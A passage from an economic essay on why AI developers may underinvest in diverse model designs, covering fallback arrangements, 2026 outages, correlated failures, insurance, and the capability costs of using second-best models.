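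If Acemoglu is right, though, rapid turnover is also a reason to expect less work on alternatives. At the recent pace, the lead would change about 22 times while a developer spent three years on an unusual design. The turnover may therefore be one of the causes of a shortage of diversity, rather than proof that the market supplies enough.

That inference is incomplete, because it depends on who can overtake a pioneer. In Kortum's version, only people working on the alternative can do so, so a pioneer's lead is fairly safe in a design that everyone else neglects. In Acemoglu's larger model, progress on the current technology also erodes the lead, because it makes equally good versions of the alternative freely available. AI is probably between these two cases. Chips, data and training methods developed for transformers can help a latecomer with a new design, but they won't reproduce everything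 the pioneer has learned about it.

### Paying for training twice

High fixed costs also discourage developers from building unusual models. A company pays for training once, however many customers it has, so with fewer customers it has to recover more from each. Suppose a model costs $300 million to train. With a million customers, the company has to earn $300 from each, above running costs, to recover that. If a more unusual model costs the same to train but attracts only 200,000 customers, the company has to earn $1,500 from each. The unusual model may fail commercially even if the other 800,000 people would be safer with it available, because they pay nothing for that safety.

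Developers have even less reason to try alternative designs if almost everyone wants the best model. But it seems they can still hope to make money without having the best one. PYMNTS reports that Meta released Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks, at $0.10 per million input tokens (the pieces of words that suppliers charge for), while IT之家 lists Fable 5.2 at $8, 80 times as much. Muse Ember's selling point is its price, though, and a cheap model may make the same mistakes as an expensive one.

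Adoption can also reinforce itself. W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can lock a market into one technology, which may not be the better one. Suppose users arrive one at a time and choose between two designs. Half value one design 5 points more than the other, and half have the opposite preference. Each earlier user of a design adds 1 point to its value for everyone, perhaps because more engineers know how to work with it. Once either design is more than 5 users ahead, every later user chooses it, including those who would have preferred the other. If users arrive in random order, a design gains this lead after 36 users on average, and chance decides which one.

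Acemoglu regards lock-in as closely related to his own mechanism, although the scientists in his model consider future profits and the users in Arthur's don't. Both mechanisms could apply to transformers. A new design earns nothing while it is unfinished, and it also has to compete with the software, specialised chips and trained staff that have accumulated around transformers over years.

### Cheap followers

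Catching up costs much less than leading. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the trained model for others to run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these models have been about four months behind the best closed models on average, or 8 points on the capability index. The lag was about three months in October 2025, according to the dated summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In more recent entries there, the lag is six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for working out furniture assembly from photographs.

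For many purposes, a model four months behind the best is a usable fallback, and the developer has already paid to train it. DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 on the index, almost the same as GPT-5 had scored eight months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, V4 Pro used about a seventh as much computing as GPT-5, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

These followers weaken the claim that too few developers can supply a capable model. They also give a pioneer less time to earn back its costs. In the two-period example, they raise *v*, which makes it less attractive to develop anything that won't sell immediately.

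### Many companies, similar designs

None of these figures measures how different the designs are. Epoch AI's table lists each model's developer, country and estimated training compute but not its internal design, so it doesn't show whether the 17 changes of leader involved different designs.

Even knowing a model's country of origin helps a buyer judge only some risks. Epoch AI reports elsewhere that every model to lead the index since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. A hospital outside both countries can download a Chinese model to protect itself if an American supplier cuts off access, but that model may do little to protect it against misread referrals. Developers that are behind can also catch up by *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and the new model probably picks up some of the stronger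 model's mistakes along with its skills.

Leading models have different strengths. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematical part of the index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. A buyer might reasonably choose Astra for calculations and Fable for code, but these scores don't measure whether the two models fail on the same referrals.

Large companies do work on alternative designs. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, for example, combine the transformer's method of relating words to one another with other methods that need less computing for long texts. But their developers adopted these methods mainly for efficiency, which customers will pay for now, so these hybrids are closer to Acemoglu's current technology than to his neglected one. A new design also doesn't guarantee different mistakes, as the earlier comparison involving Mamba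 suggested.

### What would count against underinvestment

The most direct test of whether AI developers underinvest in alternative designs would compare spending on those designs with their value to society. Developers rarely publish research budgets in enough detail for this comparison, and the total raised by start-ups with unusual designs would leave out work inside large companies. The case for underinvestment therefore rests on theory.

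Acemoglu himself says it is hard to know whether carmakers did too little research on alternatives. Even if more variety would have been better in several cases in hindsight, that would not show it was a good choice given what was known at the time. He adds that developers could also produce too much variety if being different is worth more to them than to everyone else.

If fear of being overtaken is the main obstacle, we would expect researchers to avoid an alternative once others have entered it, whereas they would follow if Kortum is right about critical mass. The nearest recent case is OpenAI's o1, its first *reasoning* model, which works through a problem at length before answering. It took the lead in December 2024. By the end of January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a rival that Epoch AI described as 30 times cheaper, and Anthropic released its own reasoning model in February.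 This seems to fit Kortum's account, although it is not a clean test because OpenAI could sell o1 immediately.

Low spending on alternatives would not prove neglect, because the right amount may be tiny. In the two-period example with a 90 per cent chance of overtaking, suppose the alternative has only a 5 per cent chance of taking over, instead of 50. Even the planner would then give it just 0.1 per cent of the scientist's time. If the alternative were also worth ten times as much when needed, as it might be to a region with no other working system, the planner would give it 8.5 per cent, but a scientist who could charge ten times as much for it would give it only 0.2 per cent.

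## What private backup and insurance can cover

Even if developers neglect unusual designs, several capable suppliers already exist, and a firm can sign contracts with two of them so that one serves as a backup. It can also buy insurance for losses the backup doesn't prevent. If these private arrangements covered most of the harm, the shortage of diversity would be small.

### Arranging a fallback

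The second contract is the easy part. A hospital that sorts referrals with one model has written instructions for it, connected it to the patient records and checked its answers on real letters. A different model may reply in a format that the records software can't read, or refuse questions about drug doses that the first one accepts. Tauschek, in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*, therefore advises firms to test a fallback in advance with their real instructions and tools, and to check its speed, its cost and where it processes data. (He is an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, which advises companies on technology.)

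The switch usually happens in a *gateway*, a program that passes the firm's requests to the model. If too many requests fail or time out, the gateway stops using the main supplier for a while and sends requests to the fallback. Switching takes more care with AI agents because they may be partway through a task. If an agent has sent three of ten letters when its model stops, and has kept no record of them, the fallback may send the same three again.

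The firm also needs computing capacity from the second supplier. It can pay to reserve that capacity or compete with other customers for whatever is available.

An unused fallback can break without anyone noticing, for example when the supplier retires the model. Suppose this happens at random about once a year, and the hospital finds out only when it runs a test. With a yearly test, the fallback is out of order 37 per cent of the time on average. A monthly test reduces that to 4 per cent and a daily test to 0.14 per cent. A simple daily test is to send a few ordinary referrals through the fallback.

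In February 2017, an operator's mistyped command removed too many servers from Amazon's S3 storage service, and recovery took more than four hours. Tauschek attributes the delay to nobody having fully restarted those systems in years. Netflix, which its engineers had designed to survive the loss of components, stayed available.

Many firms seem to have little backup. According to Bain figures in FedScoop's *The self-inflicted wounds of tech monoculture* (2025), 71 per cent of companies use only one cloud provider, and the rest spend an average of 95 per cent of their cloud budget with one provider. These figures don't cover AI models, and a small second account can still be a good fallback if the firm uses it regularly.

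A second model isn't always worth the work. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) warns that a firm has to keep testing every model it might use, and suggests getting the same model from another host instead. That avoids most of the retesting, but it protects only against outages. For some tasks, an ordinary keyword search is enough until the model is available again.

A firm that bears its own losses can work out whether a fallback is worth buying. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own 90-day availability figures of 99.64 per cent for ChatGPT and 99.4 per cent for claude.ai. At the lower rate, a firm would lose service for about 53 hours a year. If each hour cost it £5,000, the annual loss would be about £260,000, and a reliable fallback at £100,000 would be a good purchase without any subsidy. At £500 an hour, the fallback would cost more than the outages,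 so the firm would do better to wait for service to return.

### One outage and one withdrawal

On 2 June 2026, Claude returned errors for nearly six hours, from 06:04 to 11:49 UTC. The affected services included the website, the programming tool Claude Code and the API, according to Pingoru's *Elevated errors on multiple models* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's status updates. Anthropic had identified the problem by 06:39 but didn't explain it in its updates. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic's Claude AI suffered a global outage* reported the same updates that day.

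The records differ on how much of Claude failed. The title of IsDown's *Elevated errors on Opus 4.6* (2026) names one model, while Pingoru's title refers to several. If only Opus 4.6 failed, customers could have switched to another Claude model. None of these accounts mentions trouble at OpenAI or Google that morning, so a tested backup contract with either would probably have worked even if several Claude models failed.

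Ten days later, customers lost a model because of a government decision. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 American organisations had regained Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

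Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could switch to them. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so customers had had little time to become dependent on it. The same order would have been much harder to cope with if hospital referral systems had relied on the model for two years.

A hospital can leave routine referrals in a queue for six hours, but not for 19 days. Some fallbacks that work during an outage also fail when a model is withdrawn. Another company's copy of Claude might have helped during the 2 June outage, but when Fable 5 was withdrawn, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all lost it along with Anthropic's own customers. An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines would have kept running. Ben Lipczynski, a director at a software-support company, argues in TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* that a stronger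 contract would not necessarily have helped.

### When the fallbacks failed too

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual.

| Service | Start | End | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9:26 | 12:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 9:30 | Shortly after 13:00 | Outage at a Memphis data centre |
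| ChatGPT | 10:43 | 12:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 10:45 | About 11:15 | None; Google did not confirm an outage |

*US Eastern time. The Gemini times come from outside monitoring.*

A firm that normally used Claude and had ChatGPT as its fallback would have been covered for the first 77 minutes and exposed for up to 93 minutes after that. With Grok as the fallback, it would have been covered for about four minutes. Cursor, a programming tool that uses several suppliers' models, also had trouble, which it blamed on the problems at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

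Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reports that the company behind Grok apologised to unnamed partners that also used the Memphis centre. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which is in Memphis. But Anthropic did not name an outside supplier, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* stresses that nobody had demonstrated a shared failure.

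The outages may also have coincided by chance. If failures were independent, then at the availability the companies report, ChatGPT and claude.ai would both be down for about 11 minutes a year. If a typical outage lasts two or three hours, they would overlap about once every six years. A third failure on the same morning makes coincidence less likely, but one morning is not enough to estimate a correlation.

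Gemini was probably the best alternative that day, but Google's developer site reported a problem with newly created API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software. A hospital that already had a key could probably have switched to Gemini, while one that signed up during the emergency might not have been able to use it.

### Shared parts

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at hospitals, airlines and banks. The software was a shared component that many customers had probably never thought about. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in a little over an hour, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

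Fewer than 1 per cent of Windows machines failed in the CrowdStrike outage, because only those running CrowdStrike's program were vulnerable. FedScoop's article, an opinion piece by a procurement consultant, nevertheless blames reliance on Microsoft for the scale of the damage. An airline whose spare computers also ran CrowdStrike's program could lose them at the same moment as its main ones, while an airline whose spares ran different security software could keep flying. The equivalent in AI might be a gateway or safety filter that many hospitals place in front of otherwise different models.

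Suppliers can also depend on each other. Tauschek describes how a faulty update at Google Cloud in June 2025 disrupted Cloudflare, an internet services company, because one of Cloudflare's products relied on outside storage that failed at the same time. Customers who bought from both companies as a precaution could lose services from both.

### When everyone switches at once

Even a fully independent fallback can run out of capacity. Suppose three suppliers handle 60, 25 and 15 of every 100 units of work, and each normally uses 80 per cent of its capacity. If the largest fails, its customers need to move 60 units to the other two, which together have room for only 10. To take all 60, the smaller suppliers would have to leave 60 per cent of their capacity idle on ordinary days. Software that automatically repeats failed requests makes the overload worse. If 50 units are turned away and the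 software retries each one three times, the suppliers may receive another 150 units of requests.

ITPro mentions speculation that this happened on 3 September, when people who had lost access to Claude and Grok supposedly overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI attributed the problem to a routing error, which does not support that speculation, and Tauschek treats overload only as a possibility.

A clearer case outside AI is the outage of October 2021, when Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. More than 70 million people joined the rival messaging service Telegram in a day. Its founder, Pavel Durov, said that some users in the Americas may have had slower service because so many people signed up at once. Telegram coped, but an AI provider might find a similar surge harder to handle, because a language model's answer needs far more computing than a text message.

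A hospital can avoid competing for backup capacity by reserving it, provided that the supplier has not promised the same machines to others. Suppose ten hospitals each need their reserve on 2 per cent of days. If their needs are unrelated, enough shared capacity for two hospitals will suffice on all but about one day in three years. But if all ten normally use the same model, they will all need their reserve on the same day. A supplier that sold capacity for two hospitals to all ten would look reliable for weeks and then leave eight with nothing. Full reservations require five times as much capacity, so hospitals have a financial reason not to check too closely whether theirs is shared.

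### Why insurers prefer separate losses

Insurers face the same problem with money. Suppose an insurer has 100 clients, each with a 2 per cent chance of losing £1 million in a year. Claims average £2 million a year whether or not the losses are independent. If they are independent, £6 million is enough to cover all claims in more than 99.5 per cent of years. If all the clients have their losses in the same year, the insurer needs £100 million, because all 100 will claim in one year in fifty.

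Investors have to provide that money and will want a return on it. If they want 10 per cent a year on everything held beyond average claims, the premium is about £24,000 per client in the independent case and £118,000 in the shared one, although the expected loss is £20,000 in both. Few firms would pay the premium in the shared case, which is nearly six times their expected loss.

The insurer can make the policy cheaper by covering less. A cap of £100,000 per client reduces the necessary reserve to £10 million, but leaves each client with nine-tenths of its loss. An exclusion for events that hit more than ten clients at once would reduce the reserve further, but the policy would then never pay in the shared case.

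An insurer can pass the risk of an AI outage on to investors whose other holdings are unlikely to lose value at the same time. A fund that owns hurricane bonds might accept that risk for a reasonable price. Accepting it is harder if the fund also owns technology shares that would fall after a long outage.

### What insurers have done

AI-related insurance claims have been modest so far. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a November report by the insurer Allianz Commercial, which is tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. These claims include vehicle accidents that claimants attribute to faulty AI safety systems. The report suggests that such cases could cost the industry about $100 million in total, too little to put AI among its 20 largest causes of loss. Yet AI rose from tenth to second place in Allianz's 2026 ranking of business risks.

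Allianz also defines an "AI-dependency loss", which doesn't start with an AI fault but lasts longer or costs more because the firm relies on AI and has a poor fallback. An example would be a power cut that disrupts a hospital for longer because it relies on AI and its clerks have left. Insurers may already be paying for some of these losses under other names.

Some insurers have prepared to exclude AI risks. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators to allow AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to use its own at that time. An executive at the broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company,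 but not a mistake by one supplier that caused thousands of losses at once. Others sell narrow cover. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs worse than agreed.

Liability policies cover harm to other people, so a firm's own losses during an outage usually fall under cyber or business-interruption insurance, which often pays only after a waiting period of eight to twelve hours. Neither the June outage nor the September one lasted that long. The suspension of Fable 5 did, but many policies exclude losses caused by government orders. Insurance would therefore have paid little for any of the three events, and firms with a working fallback would have been much better off.

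Insurers also worry about linked losses among seemingly unrelated clients. cash.ch's *Swiss Re warnt vor wachsenden systemischen Risiken durch KI* reports a warning from Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, that one outage could produce simultaneous claims from otherwise unconnected clients and under several types of policy. *The AI Resilience Challenge*, which Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published in November 2026, distinguishes two routes to such losses. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni* (2026), *concentration* means firms depend on the same supplier or infrastructure, while *correlation* means different systems fail in similar ways. Correlation may become visible only gradually, through complaints and lawsuits at firms with no obvious connection.

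Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* reports that Zurich's study warns that using several AI suppliers creates a false sense of security. This warning goes further than the study's evidence, which comes from 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. The interviews are a good guide to what insurers fear, but they don't measure how often different systems fail together. On 3 September, a second supplier still gave some customers more than an hour of backup.

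In a paper summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, Martin Eling, an insurance economist at St. Gallen, considers operational errors insurable if they have clear causes and limited losses, and failures that hit many organisations at once much harder to insure. He recommends narrow cover, low limits and prices based on imagined scenarios, because the historical record is too short. Incident counts rose from 179 in 2023 to 453 in 2025 in one database that Allianz cites, but Eling cautions that such counts partly reflect wider use and better reporting.

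### Could premiums reward diversity?

In principle, an insurer could charge clients more for using the same system as its other clients. The insurer whose 100 clients all use one system needs to hold £100 million. If one client switched to an independent, equally reliable system, the insurer would need only £99 million, because the chance of both systems failing in the same year is only 0.04 per cent. That would save it £100,000 a year, so it could cut that client's premium from £118,000 to about £20,000. The discount would almost cover the £100,000 that the hospital in the first example lost by using the second-best model.

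To offer the discount safely, the insurer would have to know which model each client uses, who hosts it, and what other software the client puts in front of it. It would also need proof that the client had recently tested the fallback and reserved capacity on it. Above all, it would need an estimate of how often the main model and the fallback fail together on that client's work, which published benchmarks can't supply.

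Clients can also change models during a policy year. A gateway could record which model handled each request and send the insurer a summary, but clients may not want to reveal that much about their business. Still, an insurer with many clients can see when they depend on the same supplier. Insurers have also changed clients' behaviour before, when many cyber insurers made extra login checks a condition of cover after heavy ransomware losses.

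However, lower premiums can reward clients only for reducing losses that the insurer would have to pay. If a hospital isn't liable for harm to its patients, no claim follows and its premium doesn't reflect that harm. If a failure at one hospital makes failures elsewhere more harmful, an insurer with 5 per cent of the market will bear only about 5 per cent of the extra harm. Insurance can also make clients less willing to maintain a fallback, which is one reason insurers leave them with part of each loss.

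### Limited liability and rescue

Firms have less reason to buy a fallback or insurance if they won't pay for the whole loss. Suppose a company with £5 million in assets runs an AI system that has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing £50 million of harm. The expected harm is £1 million a year, but the owners can lose only what the company has, so their expected loss is £100,000. They would turn down a fallback that cost £300,000 a year, even if it removed the risk. Suppliers cover little of the remaining loss, because their service agreements usually give customers credit towards future bills rather than compensation for lost business.

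Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer showed in 2007 that banks may choose to resemble one another if they expect a government to save them only when many fail together. Firms could choose the same AI system for the same reason. Suppose a firm loses £1 million if its system fails, but a government covers 80 per cent of the loss when the whole industry stops. If the shared system and an independent one each have a 2 per cent chance of failing in any year, the firm's average annual loss is £4,000 with the shared system and £20,000 with the independent one, because the government doesn't rescue a firm that fails alone. The firm would therefore pay up to £16,000 a year to stay on the same system as everyone else.

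A government could promise in advance not to help, but few people would believe it. If all ten hospitals in a region were out of action, a minister would find it very hard to refuse them money on the grounds that they had chosen the same model.

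## What diversity costs in capability

In the first example, a hospital lost £100,000 a year by using the second-best model. That figure combines several costs with different causes.

The most obvious drawback of diversity is worse results. If a hospital's use of AI is worth *V* a year, and it sends a share *s* of the work to a model that delivers a fraction *g* less value, the hospital loses *sgV* a year. This loss grows with every referral the second model processes.

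Integration and testing cost about the same whether the second model reads ten referrals or ten thousand. Even a new model from the same supplier can break a customer's software. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) warns developers moving from older Claude models that Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if their program forces it to use a particular tool. A hospital whose program makes the model look up each patient's record would have to rewrite that step. For testing, the hospital would also need roughly 1,100 referrals with known answers to have a four-in-five chance of clearly distinguishing a model that misreads 4 per cent of referrals from one that misreads 2 per cent. A doctor marking them at three minutes each would need about 55 hours, although ten hospitals could share one marked set and reuse it for later models.

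Idle capacity costs money even when nothing fails. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on computing for its main model, and a second supplier charges 40 per cent of the normal price to hold the same capacity in reserve. The full reserve costs $4 million a year, but a reserve for the most urgent tenth of the work costs $400,000. The supplier could also use the reserved machines for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer, and drop those jobs in an emergency. TecAdmin lists Fable 5.2 at half price for batch jobs, so the machines would still earn something.

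Duplicated training is a cost of diversity only if nobody would otherwise have trained the second model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already train competing models for profit, so a hospital that adds one of them as a fallback causes no extra training. If someone builds a model just so that an alternative exists, the full cost of training it is a cost of diversity.

Making models different can also mean training each on less data. Suppose ten hospitals have 100,000 marked referrals in total, and a model's error rate falls with the fourth root of the amount of data. If two models were trained on half the referrals each, each would make about 19 per cent more mistakes than a model trained on all of them, so an error rate of 2 per cent would become about 2.4 per cent. Training both models on all the referrals would avoid this loss, but they would probably share more mistakes.

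### Current gaps and prices

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models for buyers, tested the leading models on the same nine tests and recorded what each task cost.

| Model | Developer | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | Anthropic | 35 | $0.98 |

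*The first three models ran at their highest effort setting, which lets a model work longest on each task.*

A buyer who moved from Opus 5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol would lose 3 points and save seven-eighths of the cost. A hospital that wants a fallback model on its own machines would lose much more. The best open-weight model in the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, but its developer had not yet released the weights. The best models that anyone could download scored 32, 26 points behind the leader.

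Fable 5.2 has since raised the top score to 65, at $26.54 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Whether the extra points are worth the money depends on the work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi writes that for most purposes it is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic itself recommends for most tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its price isn't justified for many tasks.

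One of the nine tests is close to real work. It consists of 132 coding tasks in existing open-source projects, and an attempt succeeds only if the project's maintainer would accept the change. Opus 5.5 succeeded 46 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1 Terra 42 per cent, and the best open-weight model 28 per cent. GPT-6.1 Terra averaged $0.96 per task across all nine tests.

The technology site VentureBeat ran a smaller trial on its own software, a program of about 8,400 lines that processes survey answers. According to Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, the testers planted five kinds of bug and gave each of four models three attempts at every kind.

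| Model | Successes out of 15 | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 |

Cost per success leaves out the cost of failures. If a programmer has to fix each bug the model fails to fix, the DeepSeek model is cheapest only when each of those fixes costs less than about $5.60. Opus is cheapest between $5.60 and $60, and Fable is cheapest above $60. These thresholds are rough because they are based on only 15 attempts. With one more success, Opus would have been cheaper than Fable whatever the programmer's fix cost, and it got that success in a second round that allowed more steps per attempt.

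The two models that did about equally well both come from Anthropic, so a firm that used one to back up the other would still depend on a single supplier. The trial included no model from OpenAI or Google, though comparing against one would have been more useful to a firm that wanted protection from losing Anthropic's models.

### Why an average gap can mislead

In VentureBeat's trial, all four models fixed the simplest bug every time, and none fixed the hardest, in which two faults masked each other. Over all 15 attempts, Fable's success rate was 40 percentage points above the DeepSeek model's. The entire gap came from the other three bugs, where Fable succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts and the DeepSeek model in 1, a difference of 67 points. If most of a hospital's referrals are as easy for models as the simplest bug was, the hospital would lose almost nothing by sending those to the cheapest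 model. If the fallback had to read the difficult letters too, the 40-point average would understate the loss.

By contrast, a small gap in capability can matter a lot when a job is worthless unless every part is right. In July, Artificial Analysis tested models on legal work, marking each document against a list of requirements. Fable 5 met 93.6 per cent of the requirements and the open-weight GLM-5.2 met 91.0 per cent. But Fable 5, the leader, met every requirement in only 14.2 per cent of tasks, at about $18.90 per task. Suppose each document has 30 requirements and a model meets each one independently. At 93.6 per cent, the model would get everything right in 14 per cent of documents, and at 91.0 per cent, in only 6 per cent. A law firm whose staff rewrite every draft would hardly notice the difference, but one that wanted finished documents would get fewer than half as many from GLM-5.2.

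An overall score also averages over different kinds of work. Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by one point on the October index, but it trails by 11 points on research-level physics (61 per cent against 72) and leads by 4 on the coding test. Six models came first on at least one of the nine tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 8.7 points on a software engineering test but trailed it by 2.5 on a test of business workflows. A firm that used Fable for software and Carbon for business workflows might lose no capability by using two models, and could even gain some.

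The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* describes eight industry rankings from July. Fable 5 came first in all of them, while the order of the models below the top tier depended on the industry. Buyers who wanted the best results that month therefore had reason to choose different fallbacks, but not different main models.

The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis changed its set of tests in October, the best open-weight model went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Developers' own comparisons need particular care. OpenAI says that its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on multistep professional work at about 5 per cent of the cost. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113.

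### One model or several on the same data

In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested whether dividing data among several models can help later. They studied *model collapse*, the decline that can occur when models train repeatedly on model-written text. Each round loses some rare information and adds some errors, and the next round trains on the result.

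Hodel and West divided about 800,000 tokens of text from Wikipedia articles equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 identical copies of a small language model, so each of 16 models got a sixteenth of the text. After training, each model wrote a continuation of every passage in its share. Hodel and West then pooled and shuffled the continuations, divided them equally among the models and trained the models again. They ran ten rounds, the first on the original text and the rest on the models' output. They did this with two families of model, OPT-125M and GPT-2, each with about 125 million *parameters*, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

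After each round, Hodel and West measured *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts real text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. They tested every model on the same Wikipedia passages, which were not in its training data. They averaged the results over the models in a group and then over the rounds completed so far. The best level of diversity was the number of models that gave the lowest average.

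In the first round, the single model with all the data did best. Its average performance stayed ahead for three rounds in the OPT family and two in the GPT-2 family. Over ten rounds, a group of four had the best average in both families. The groups of 16 started badly because each model had so little training data, but they improved while the single model got rapidly worse. When Hodel and West extended the OPT experiment to 20 rounds, the optimal number of models continued to rise.

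The best number of models depends on how long one waits. In a hypothetical case, a single model starts at a perplexity of 30 and gets worse by 5 each round, while a divided group stays at 40. The two are equal in the third round, but their averages over all rounds so far are equal only after the fifth. From then on, the divided group has the lower average.

With larger models of about 350 million parameters, 16 was the best number over ten rounds. Replacing a tenth of the models' output with original text in each round improved the results but barely changed the best number. Making the models' writing more random didn't change it much either.

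Part of the benefit may come from giving each model less bad text to train on, rather than from variety. But two models trained on different portions of the text did better than two trained on the same portion, even though each model had the same amount. Hodel and West's explanation is that a model has little to learn from its own output, while another model's output may contain something it has lost. Pairing an OPT model with a GPT-2 model also worked better than pairing two models from the same family.

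The early loss in capability from dividing the data disappeared when the second model was trained on previously unused text, and when each model was tested on the kind of text it had been trained on. A model trained only on one region's referrals might do worse than a general model on a national test and still be better for that region.

These experiments support the idea that variety can slow one kind of decline, but they provide little evidence about how many frontier models the world should have. Hodel and West estimate that leading models probably have trillions of parameters and train on about a million times as much text as the models in the experiments. Developers of leading models can also filter out poor text, add new human writing and check some answers automatically, whereas the experiments replaced at least nine-tenths of the text with unfiltered output in each round. Leading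 models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index have kept rising, so the index shows no sign of a collapse. But scores in maths and coding could rise even as models lose rare facts.

Perplexity is also the wrong measure for a hospital choosing a fallback, because it does not show how often two models make the same mistakes. Hodel and West averaged the models' separate results and did not test for shared mistakes. By the last round, the models' scores on the original text had moved closer together in every group, which suggests that the models lost variety even where dividing the data improved their average.

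The experiment's design does contain an externality. Each model's output becomes training text for the others, so a developer who paid for unusual data would improve its rivals' models along with its own.

### Four arrangements compared

Suppose AI is worth £10 million a year to each of ten hospitals, and the second-best model delivers 5 per cent less value. Each supplier's model is down on 2 per cent of days, independently of the other's. An untested standby costs each hospital £5,000 a year and works half the time. A connected and tested standby costs £50,000 a year and always works unless its supplier is down too. Building a model from separate data or to a separate design costs the region another £3 million a year.

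| Arrangement | Extra cost a year | Hospital-days without a model a year | Referrals that the main model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | £0 | 73 | 100% |
| Untested standby | £50,000 | 37 | 100% |
| Standby that reads a tenth of referrals | £1 million | 1.5 | 90% |
| Three hospitals on the second model, with no switching | £1.5 million | 73 | 70% |
| Separately built standby that reads a tenth of referrals | £4 million | 1.5 | 90% |

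*Invented figures, before any charge for reserved capacity.*

The untested standby is good value if it works half the time, because it avoids each hospital-day without a model for about £1,400. Moving from there to regular use costs about £27,000 for each further day avoided. That is roughly what the model is worth to a hospital on an ordinary day, so regular use is worth the money only if losing the model does extra harm. A daily test without regular use would save the £500,000 lost to worse results and still catch most breakages. Regular use, though, keeps staff familiar with the second model and lets them see mistakes that a few test letters might not reveal.

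Dividing the hospitals looks like poor value by comparison, because it costs more and avoids no hospital-days. But an outage of the main model stops seven hospitals instead of ten, and nobody has to switch or pay for reserved capacity. If reserving capacity cost each hospital more than £50,000 a year, dividing the hospitals would be cheaper than giving all ten a regularly used standby. Dividing them also limits the damage from an unnoticed mistake, since the main model reads only 70 per cent of the referrals. If the second model suits three of the hospitals better, dividing them may cost nothing.

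In this example, the separately built standby costs four times as much as the ordinary one and protects no better against outages. The extra £3 million is worth paying only if the new model avoids enough of the mistakes that the existing models share, and developers can't promise that in advance.

### When the premium is worth paying

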